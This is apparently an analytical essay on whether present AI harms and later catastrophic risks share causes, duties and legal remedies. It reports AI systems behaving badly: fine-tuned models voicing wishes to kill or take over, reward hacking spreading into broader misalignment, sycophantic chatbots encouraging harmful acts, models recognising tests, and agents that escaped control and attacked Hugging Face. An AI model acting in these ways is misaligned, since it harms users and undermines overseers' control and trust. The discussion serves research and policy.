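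Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so it may only reflect a change in who gives feedback. More troublingly, users rated the worrying conversations higher than average. Companies that train their models on user approval may therefore make the problem worse without meaning to, and they can't rely on dissatisfied customers to correct it.

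The study measures what might happen to individuals. Sharma and colleagues extend this to society with an argument they did not test. They think people who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone, and that an increasing amount of important work could then express values its supposed authors don't hold.

### From failing news to a failed crisis response

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI weakens the news, people stop believing reliable information, officials cannot organise a response to an emergency, and the emergency becomes a permanent collapse. Researchers could examine each of these steps separately.

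| Link | Support so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI weakens news organisations | Readers click through to news sites far less often from chatbots than from search engines | How much of journalism's decline AI has caused, since the decline began earlier |
| People stop believing reliable information | Sharma and colleagues found users who adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and acted on them | Whether this lowers trust across a whole country |
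| Distrust ruins the response to an emergency | Kasirzadeh's story | How much worse the response becomes |
| The failed response leads to permanent collapse | Kasirzadeh's story | A reason why survivors could not rebuild |

The evidence stops where the argument reaches existential risk. Comparing how countries fared in the pandemic is a natural way to examine the third link, because they entered it with different levels of trust. But the comparison could show only that trust matters in an emergency, not that AI had reduced it.

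Someone who treats AI as a risk factor needs to accept only the first three links, since the emergency could be an engineered epidemic, which would be dangerous enough without the fourth. Anyone who doubts the later links still has good reason to protect journalism, because false beliefs about medicine or elections already harm the people who hold them.

### Would people notice and change course?

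A slow danger leaves time for correction. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that the societies they describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people notice what is happening, organise and fight back. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. In 2026, state attorneys general sued OpenAI and members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which supports this criticism.

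The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies can use their profits to influence law and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. The tobacco example also supports Jedlička, since governments did eventually restrict smoking, though only after many people had died.

Jedlička argues that people might resist gradual disempowerment successfully and still end up in a violent conflict over AI. People act on what they expect, which is why a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail. The expectation of superintelligence might likewise cause an upheaval before anyone builds it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

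Slowness helps only if people can still change course. The right to sue over a rejected job application will probably still exist in ten years, but a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Workers who wait for clearer evidence may therefore lose their leverage before the evidence arrives. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular culture that people still create. Collecting these figures would cost little compared with most proposals to slow AI down. If the figures hardly changed as AI improved, Jedlička's side would have a much stronger case.

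### How a narrow fault can spread through a model

The technical version of the argument is easier to test. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that it expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the training examples contained neither. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

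*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same faulty code as material for a computer security course. So the code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip bad code to a user.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* adds evidence for this explanation. It identifies a pattern of activity, roughly a "persona", that exists in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4%.

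The rate depends heavily on the questions, the model and the training data. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after narrow fine-tuning on medicine, finance and sport. By contrast, *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on a mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

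Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much broader test on 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then asked both versions to complete 240 sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of one model finished it with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described making the person beg for their life at gunpoint and then shooting them.

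Schreiber and Goldstein ran the whole procedure twice with different random starting points. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned both times, and both were among the largest, with more than 200 billion weights each. Three more became misaligned once. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

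These results suggest that a developer who checks for emergent misalignment can avoid it. But if larger models are more susceptible, a developer who tests a method on a small model may miss problems that would appear in larger future models, as Pan and colleagues found with reward hacking. However, the evidence for a link with size comes from only 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size outsiders can only estimate.

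#### Cheating in ordinary training

Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined reward hacking, which is closer to everyday development because it can arise without anyone planting it. They studied it in training environments that Anthropic actually uses. According to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), reward hacking there led to broader misalignment, both on safety tests and in realistic tasks the model carried out as an agent.

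Anthropic also found remedies, including more varied safety training and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the trainers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn it as a form of disobedience. This resembles the security course example, where training on the same code did little damage once the code had an innocent purpose. In a different experiment, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could bring much of the misalignment back.

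Eshuijs and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily reproduce the result or tell how far it applies to other models, because Anthropic's models are closed and the company published few details of the training. Schreiber and Goldstein mention another study of reward hacking that found little or no wider misalignment in two smaller open models.

Eshuijs and colleagues ran experiments on a fault that already harms people. They trained 11 small models to please simulated users, half of whom were easy to exploit, for instance because they wanted approval for something harmful. When one of these users, an aspiring fashion model, was thinking of smoking to stay thin, the chatbot replied, "I think you'd be a fool not to try". Larger models gave less of this harmful encouragement when playing a therapist, but more when acting as a general chatbot. Nobody can therefore assume that such a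 fault will simply grow or fade as models improve.

They also checked whether standard safety tests could predict which models would learn to exploit users, and most could not. Scores on two common tests of social bias were only weakly and inconsistently related to it. A test of sycophancy predicted it much better, at least where the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear. The experiment used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and another AI model played the users, so the numbers may not carry over to frontier models. Still, this is direct evidence against treating safety as a single quality, so a developer who has made a model less prejudiced cannot assume that it has also become less manipulative.

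*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people give them, but could not determine whether they would ever do so on a scale that threatened humanity. Newer experiments show that this behavior can spread from one task to many. None shows a model developing this behavior into a plan and pursuing it despite people's attempts to stop it. The experiments also track the behavior within a single model, while the claim that today's harms are early stages of later dangers is mostly about that model's successors.

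### Where causes and remedies differ

Some later dangers have no present counterpart. Flattery and cheating are easy to study because models already score higher by doing them. By contrast, a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to overpower people would cause no smaller incidents to learn from beforehand. A model that gives expert help with a pathogen to a terrorist is doing what the user asked, so making models more obedient would not prevent this.

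Even Kasirzadeh, who wants to unite the two concerns, recommends different institutions for them. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced projects for decisive risk, similar to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find for accumulative risk. Brauner and Chan also concede that the two concerns sometimes require different work. Removing prejudice from training data probably does little to control a superintelligence, and rejected applicants aren't helped by a limit on using AI to build better AI.

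A measure can also help with one concern and make the other worse. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it for bias much more thoroughly, but the release cannot be undone if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Which research serves both concerns

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted the 383 safety papers reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned systems that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases, and the next largest concerned a lack of monitoring. The few papers that dealt explicitly with existential risk fell into the smallest group. They conclude that AI safety is mostly a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, as in aviation or nuclear power, and that the field should welcome people who don't share the fear of extinction.

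Their method may exaggerate this. They searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in the study of noisy data, though they limited the problem by excluding papers that gave no safety motivation. The review also predates the experiments on emergent misalignment and the wide use of agents. We cannot tell from a paper's topic whether its methods would still work on a far more capable system.

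The table sorts some kinds of work by what they could plausibly do for each concern.

| Work | Against present harms | Against later dangers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditing | Has exposed bias in facial recognition | Could catch systems that evade control | Models increasingly recognise tests |
| Robustness | Fewer errors in unusual cases | Safeguards that hold against people seeking weapons | No help if a system reliably pursues the wrong aim |
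| Interpretability | Can help explain why software rejected someone | Might reveal a harmful "persona" or hidden aim | Explanations can be plausible but wrong |
| Incident reporting | Shows which products injure people | Records near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in | Useless for a danger that gives no early signs |
| Removing prejudice from training data | Fairer decisions | Little or none | Does not reliably reduce other faults |
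| Limits on using AI to build better AI | Little or none | More time to prepare | May delay useful products |

Interpretability is probably the best example of work that has moved from present harms to later dangers. Researchers first wanted models whose decisions people could understand and challenge. Some now use related methods to look for the causes of misalignment, as in the experiments on personas.

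A project that helps a little with both present harms and later dangers may achieve less than one that helps a great deal with either, so it is not always the best use of money. It does keep some of its value whoever is right about the risk of extinction, which makes it a sensible first choice for a funder who is unsure. But a funder who paid for nothing else would neglect every danger that has no present counterpart, along with many people who now need a remedy for harm from one particular program.

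### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI could still support the same measures. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas propose that the two sides use an incompletely theorized agreement, a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do without agreement on why. It suits cases where action is urgent and nobody expects to resolve the underlying dispute soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way.

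Stix and Maas suggest four subjects for such agreements: the publication of research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities monitor and shape people's behaviour. Someone who wants to protect citizens' privacy this year can vote for the same restriction on monitoring technology as someone who fears that a regime could use it to fix its values in place for ever.

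Advocates of unity cite earlier technologies as evidence that it helps. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003, which left a caricatured picture of their field. These cases are suggestive, but the superpowers had their own reasons to sign a treaty, and a few examples cannot show how often unity is decisive.

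Stix and Maas acknowledge three drawbacks to an agreement without shared reasons. It may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Its terms may also be as vague as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas advise tying any agreement to specific measures, such as certification that requires named safety tests.

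Brauner and Chan also recommend auditing, but present harms and later dangers call for different kinds of audit. Someone worried about discrimination would want auditors to examine a product as employers and hospitals use it. Someone worried about misalignment would want them inside the company before its own staff start relying on a new model. Both people could sign a demand for "independent audits" and later discover that the auditors had time for only one of these jobs. If the agreement specified both inspections and a budget for each, the two sides would have to argue about priorities at the start, while each still needed the other's support.

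## Who is responsible now for harm that comes later?

Even if two sides agree to divide a budget for audits, someone still has to pay the auditors and act on what they find. Deciding who has that duty is hard before any harm has happened, because people usually assign responsibility by asking who caused an injury.

Backward-looking responsibility is blame or legal liability for something already done. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent a future outcome. A driver who hits a cyclist is responsible in the backward-looking sense. A lifeguard is responsible for swimmers before anyone is in trouble, and must rescue them even after doing nothing to endanger them. A lifeguard who neglects this forward-looking duty can be blamed later if somebody drowns.

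Before blaming someone for a harm, people normally ask whether that person contributed to it, knew or should have known of the danger, and could have acted otherwise. When the harm lies in the future, nobody has caused it yet and any knowledge of it is a forecast, but the people who could prevent it may still have most of their options open.

### Duties without an injury

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology had created duties that older ethics had not needed. For most of history, people's actions mainly affected those close to them in place and time, so morality could concentrate on those people. Nuclear weapons, pollution and genetic engineering gave people power over those who will live much later. Jonas compared this to a parent's power over a newborn, whose helplessness is reason enough for a duty even though the child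 can offer nothing in return.

Jonas knew that the power of modern technology had outgrown anyone's ability to predict its effects. He concluded that people have a duty to investigate distant effects, and that the gloomier forecast deserves more weight when humanity's survival is at stake. Favoring the gloomier forecast in every decision would forbid too much, since someone can make a gloomy forecast about almost anything, including a delay to a new medicine. Jonas applied the rule only to gambles with the whole of humanity, which he thought nobody had the right to take, even for a great benefit.

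In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political theorist Iris Marion Young considers harms that have no obvious culprit. She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when a developer buys the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car to reach her job, cannot then pay the deposit on a new flat, and faces homelessness. The landlord, the developer and the employer have all acted lawfully and even decently. In her view, everyone who takes part in the processes that produce such structural injustice shares a duty to change them, mostly by organising with others, but blame is the wrong response. She thought those with more power over the processes, or who gain more from them, should do more.

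Young was writing about people who are already suffering, so her account fits accumulative risk better than it fits a sudden disaster from a system that doesn't exist yet.

In *Is AI a Problem for Forward Looking Moral Responsibility?* (2022), the philosopher Fabio Tollon argues that people still have a duty to prevent harm from AI systems that keep learning after release. This can be doubted because a duty to prevent something seems to require control, and such a system may pursue its goals by means its makers never chose. Tollon answers that people who build experimental technology are taking a risk, and they are answerable for taking it even if they cannot foresee every consequence. He thinks they should also assess what a system will mean for the society that uses it, which they can do without predicting particular accidents.

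| Account | Causal contribution | Knowledge | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for a past harm | The person helped to cause it | They knew of the danger or should have known | They could have acted otherwise |
| Jonas | None yet; the power to cause harm is enough | Finding out is part of the duty | Power creates the duty |
| Young | Taking part in the process that produces the harm, even innocently | Some understanding of how the process works | Determines how much each person owes |
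| Tollon | Creating or deploying the system | Awareness of taking a risk, without full foresight | Some control over what one builds and releases |

On all three accounts of forward-looking duty, people can have obligations before anyone can prove a danger, but the accounts differ over who has the most. Jonas's argument implies that it is whoever has the most power, and the Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues similarly held AI developers and governance bodies most responsible. Young spreads the duty much more widely, which fits the facts better but makes it easier for each person to leave the work to others.

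### Training an assistant to please

Suppose a company is deciding whether to train its assistant partly on user approval, which would make it more likely to give answers people like. Approval is easy to collect and often indicates a good answer, so training on it is not obviously careless.

At the training stage, the company can know the general danger but not who will be harmed. Anthropic researchers had reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. The company can still change almost anything. It can give approval less weight, pay experts to grade a sample of answers, or build a test for sycophancy before training starts. Nobody can blame the company for an injury yet, but both it and the engineers who choose the scoring meet Tollon's conditions for a duty.

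On 25 April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o. According to its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. After the launch, OpenAI found that the model was validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive acts, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. It has since called the launch the wrong decision.

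OpenAI had not built a test for the problem, so it could fairly say that it had no measurement showing one. A trial of whether users liked the model could hardly reveal the harm from training a model to be liked. Jonas's duty to find out has some force here, because a company that could have learned of a danger with modest effort cannot use its ignorance as an excuse.

By the time complaints arrive, the company knows much more but can do somewhat less. If it runs the model on its own machines, it can restore the old version within days, as OpenAI did, but it can't undo the conversations users have already had. If it has published the weights, it can't even withdraw the model. Sharma and colleagues found that users tend to like the worrying conversations, so complaints are an unreliable way to detect this fault. The company therefore has to look for harm among people who have not complained.

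The company's responsibility for each model also depends on what it learned from earlier ones. Trying approval training before anyone had studied it was an understandable mistake, but a developer who uses it the same way on a third model, after published research and a public withdrawal, has much less excuse, even if that model has not yet hurt anyone.

### The fix that is always coming

Technologists can escape such a duty by talking about the next model. In 2010, the computer scientist Paul Dourish and the technology researcher Genevieve Bell described technologists' fixation on a "proximate future" just around the corner. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (Burrell, 2023), they argued that this habit absolves technologists of responsibility for the present. Burrell applied the idea to the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI,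 which Sam Altman signed shortly after suggesting that European rules on present concerns, such as privacy and policing, might drive OpenAI out of Europe.

In the approval case, the company's excuse would be that the next version will flatter people less. The best reply is that people are using this version, and a company that understands a fault well enough to promise a fix can already warn users or switch off a feature. The excuse is sound if the product has not been released. It may also be sound if no one yet knows how to remove the fault, users have received a clear warning and the benefits justify keeping the product available.

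Burrell also complains that a danger which has not quite arrived cannot be disproved, but this is true only of forecasts without a date. Burrell's own examples include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, which people could check against the shortage of radiologists that followed. Predictions of disaster also bear on responsibility differently from promises of improvement. Someone who promises improvement is asking for patience, but a maker who predicts a catastrophe from its own kind of product is admitting that it knows of the danger.

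### Many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson named another difficulty, the problem of many hands. In the approval case, one employee designs the rating button, another sets the weight of the ratings, a third runs the trial, a manager approves the launch, and millions of users press the button. Each of these people can truthfully say that the result did not depend on them.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover showed in 1975 what is wrong with this reasoning. He imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, yet the villagers go just as hungry. If each share of a harm counted as nothing, a group could do any amount of harm without blame by dividing it finely enough. So we have to ask what the group is doing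 together, and then what each member could do about it.

Some people who work on a model are not responsible for harm it causes later. A contract worker who rates answers without learning their purpose lacks the knowledge to be at fault, and a junior engineer may have no means of stopping a launch. The executives who divided the work are still responsible, because they could have arranged for someone to see all of it. The practical remedy is to name someone before release who receives all the test results, must sign off on the model and has the authority to stop the release.

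### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Developers of frontier models often defend their work by pointing to their rivals. Amodei writes that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed, so that others compete on safety. In the November sequel, Amodei adds that when many groups can build powerful AI, how each one does it matters enormously.

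The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic version of this dilemma in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, a keener man will take it and work harder. Williams thought George might still have good reason to refuse, since people are specially responsible for what they themselves do.

George's laboratory has one vacancy, so taking the job would keep the other man out. The AI industry has no fixed number of places, and this difference matters even to someone who cares only about outcomes. Suppose a careless developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's has a 5% chance. If the careful developer replaces the careless one, the risk halves. If both build, and their chances of failure are independent, the total risk rises to 14.5%. The careful developer then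 makes the world safer only if its example, research or lobbying cuts its rival's risk to below about 5.3%.

The argument also weakens as a company moves ahead, because a company in the lead cannot claim that it is only keeping up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is now winning the race it deplores, and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable because regulation changes what is profitable.

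So competition is a sound excuse only under fairly narrow conditions. A rival must really be about to do the same thing, about as soon, and the company's participation must make the outcome safer than its absence would. The company must also support rules that would bind everyone, since such rules would remove the need for the excuse. Amodei supports them at least in words. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, quotes his view that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies. Someone who pleads competition while funding campaigns against regulation does not meet this last condition.

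Competition law limits what AI companies may agree among themselves. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. AI users have already brought a proposed class action accusing the leading AI companies of breaking antitrust law by collaborating. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in November that a federal judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. But a developer needs no agreement with a competitor to slow down, publish its reasons and ask for a law.

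### What the law can do before the damage

The law of negligence takes probabilities into account. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. But a claimant must also show that the carelessness caused actual damage of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. Under strict product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defect in the product injured someone. Both rules were designed for people who have already suffered a loss.

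*Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, sued in March on behalf of a 49-year-old woman who says that long conversations with ChatGPT caused her severe psychiatric injury. She accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of rushing the product to market without adequate safeguards. New Jersey Globe's *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions* quotes the complaint's claim that ChatGPT had validated other vulnerable users' delusions and that OpenAI was well aware of the risks. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, describe seven similar product-liability actions over psychological harm.

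The woman still has to prove her case, and the cause of a psychiatric illness is hard to establish. But a court has an identifiable person, an injury and presumably a record of the conversations to examine. A court may still dismiss a claim when the injury is undisputed. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims.

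A catastrophe that has not happened has no injured claimant, and an extinction would leave nobody to sue. The prospect of paying later also deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected payment is at most $10 billion, or 1% of its value. Insurance would not close that gap. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

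Courts can issue injunctions to forbid conduct before it does damage, but they usually want evidence that serious harm is likely and close. A forecast with no date or mechanism doesn't meet that standard. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent an AI disaster. According to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from deploying ChatGPT in the state until it could show adequate safety measures. OpenAI answered that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president.

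### The suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Platkin filed a very different case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on behalf of four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and Heat Initiative. The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order would also stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into such models on their own.

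The nonprofits are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- having AI systems build ever better versions of themselves;
- building superintelligence, or AI with human-level general abilities;
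- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that might slip out of their makers' control.

The claim about hacking is easier to argue than the one about superintelligence, because hacking is already a crime and some of it has already happened. No American statute forbids developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits rely on broader grounds to oppose it, including California's policy of promoting safe AI development and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. A court could accept the claim about hacking and reject the rest.

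Since 2004, the law has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. This probably explains why the nonprofits say, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that such spending can meet the requirement if it serves an organisation's existing mission and is not part of preparing the lawsuit. The case may therefore depend at first on how the four nonprofits used their staff's time.

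The complaint quotes the companies' leaders to show that the companies knew of the danger. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Altman's remark is weak evidence, and even the man who sued in Hawaii thought Altman was probably joking. Amodei's estimate is better evidence of awareness, but it is about AI in general and doesn't show that a particular Anthropic model would cause the disaster or that stopping five companies would prevent it.

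If such candid warnings help plaintiffs in court, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them, and the public will lose some of its best evidence about what developers believe. Yet it would be strange if a company that announced a grave danger had no greater duty than one that had noticed nothing. Courts could reduce the problem by considering what a company did after recognising the danger, so that an executive who warned and then took precautions would be better off than one who kept quiet.

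According to Athrappully, the complaint also cites a California law that bars the developer of an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiffs must still prove the harm.

Bot Mutiny found no response from any defendant and no ruling as of 13 November, and none seems to have followed by early December.

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general used the same law against OpenAI, but over past events. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. OpenAI reportedly told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California has a much easier task than the nonprofits, since it can point to systems that someone entered without permission.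 It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay only $200,000. A court could count differently, though, and the state also wants injunctions and any profits from the misconduct.

A suit over past harm can affect later danger through an injunction. Florida sued OpenAI in June over injuries to ChatGPT's users, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled when Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported on the case in November. But after Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had added safeguards.

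## How the framing shapes law and public bodies

A court usually needs an injured claimant, but a legislature can create duties before anyone is hurt. Lawmakers have to decide which harm a law addresses, at what stage of a system's life the duties apply, and what evidence triggers them. These choices are a better guide than their speeches to whether they treat AI risk as a present or a future problem.

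### Two sets of duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both present harms and later dangers. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, mainly regulated how AI is used. It listed uses it considered high-risk, such as sorting job applications and scoring borrowers, and required the makers of such systems to check their data for bias, keep records and let people overrule the software. ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were negotiating, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models.

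Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use, so the Act covers even a small firm's simple program for sorting CVs. For general-purpose models, the main test is the amount of computation used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if that amount exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers must notify the Commission while they are developing such a model. They must also test it, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

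"Systemic risk" covers present harms as well as later dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside biological weapons and loss of control.

Neither set of duties depends on proof that a particular system has injured someone. But lawmakers drew up the high-risk list knowing that similar software had discriminated, whereas for general-purpose models they used computation as a rough sign of dangers that nobody had measured well. The Act treats both kinds of breach as equally serious. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a general-purpose developer as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and large companies that break the high-risk rules face the same maximum.

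### What the digital omnibus delayed

The European Union's rules for high-risk uses of AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
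| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on content from generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
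| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

So people must wait another 16 months for protection against discrimination and error in decisions about their jobs, loans and schooling, while the rules on catastrophic risk kept their dates. But lawmakers did act on another present harm with the new ban on sexual images, which the Commission had not proposed. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, explains that parliament and governments added it after Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated sexual deepfakes on a huge scale the previous winter.

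For some high-risk systems, the delay could become permanent. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its maker significantly changes the design after the starting date. A company that lawfully sells even one copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same program for years without meeting the new requirements. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, has warned that this encourages companies to put their riskier systems on the market early (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).

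Older general-purpose models get no such exemption. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* gives August 2027 as the deadline for those released before August 2025. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a deadline too, in August 2030.

The exemption is probably less useful for software that changes often, since replacing the model inside a hiring program would likely count as a significant change. Employers must also still obey older laws on discrimination and data protection. But an applicant rejected by an unchanged program in 2029 might lack the records that would help prove discrimination.

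The official reasons for the delay have nothing to do with catastrophe, which weakens its apparent support for the distraction argument. The European Union blames late technical standards and late national authorities, which threatened to make compliance much more expensive. Borg Bugeja (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* that the Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start 6 or 12 months after it had confirmed that support for compliance was ready, with the present dates as the latest possible. Lobbying may also have contributed. Soares cites a count by two campaign groups in which 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations.

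The number of companies involved probably also mattered. Only a few developers train the largest general-purpose models, but many employers, banks and software firms make or use high-risk systems, so rules for those systems cost more to introduce and have more opponents. This would be true even if EU policymakers had never considered superintelligence.

### From forbidding to disclosing in California

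California's legislators tried to regulate future dangers first. SB 1047, a bill they passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and no such model was known to exist at the time. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. If a violation caused injury, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

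Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether anyone was using them for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The EU's high-risk list rests on roughly the same reasoning. But the models were no longer hypothetical by February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that xAI had used more than 10^26 operations to train it. A legislature that had waited for such a model before drafting a law would have been too late to regulate its release.

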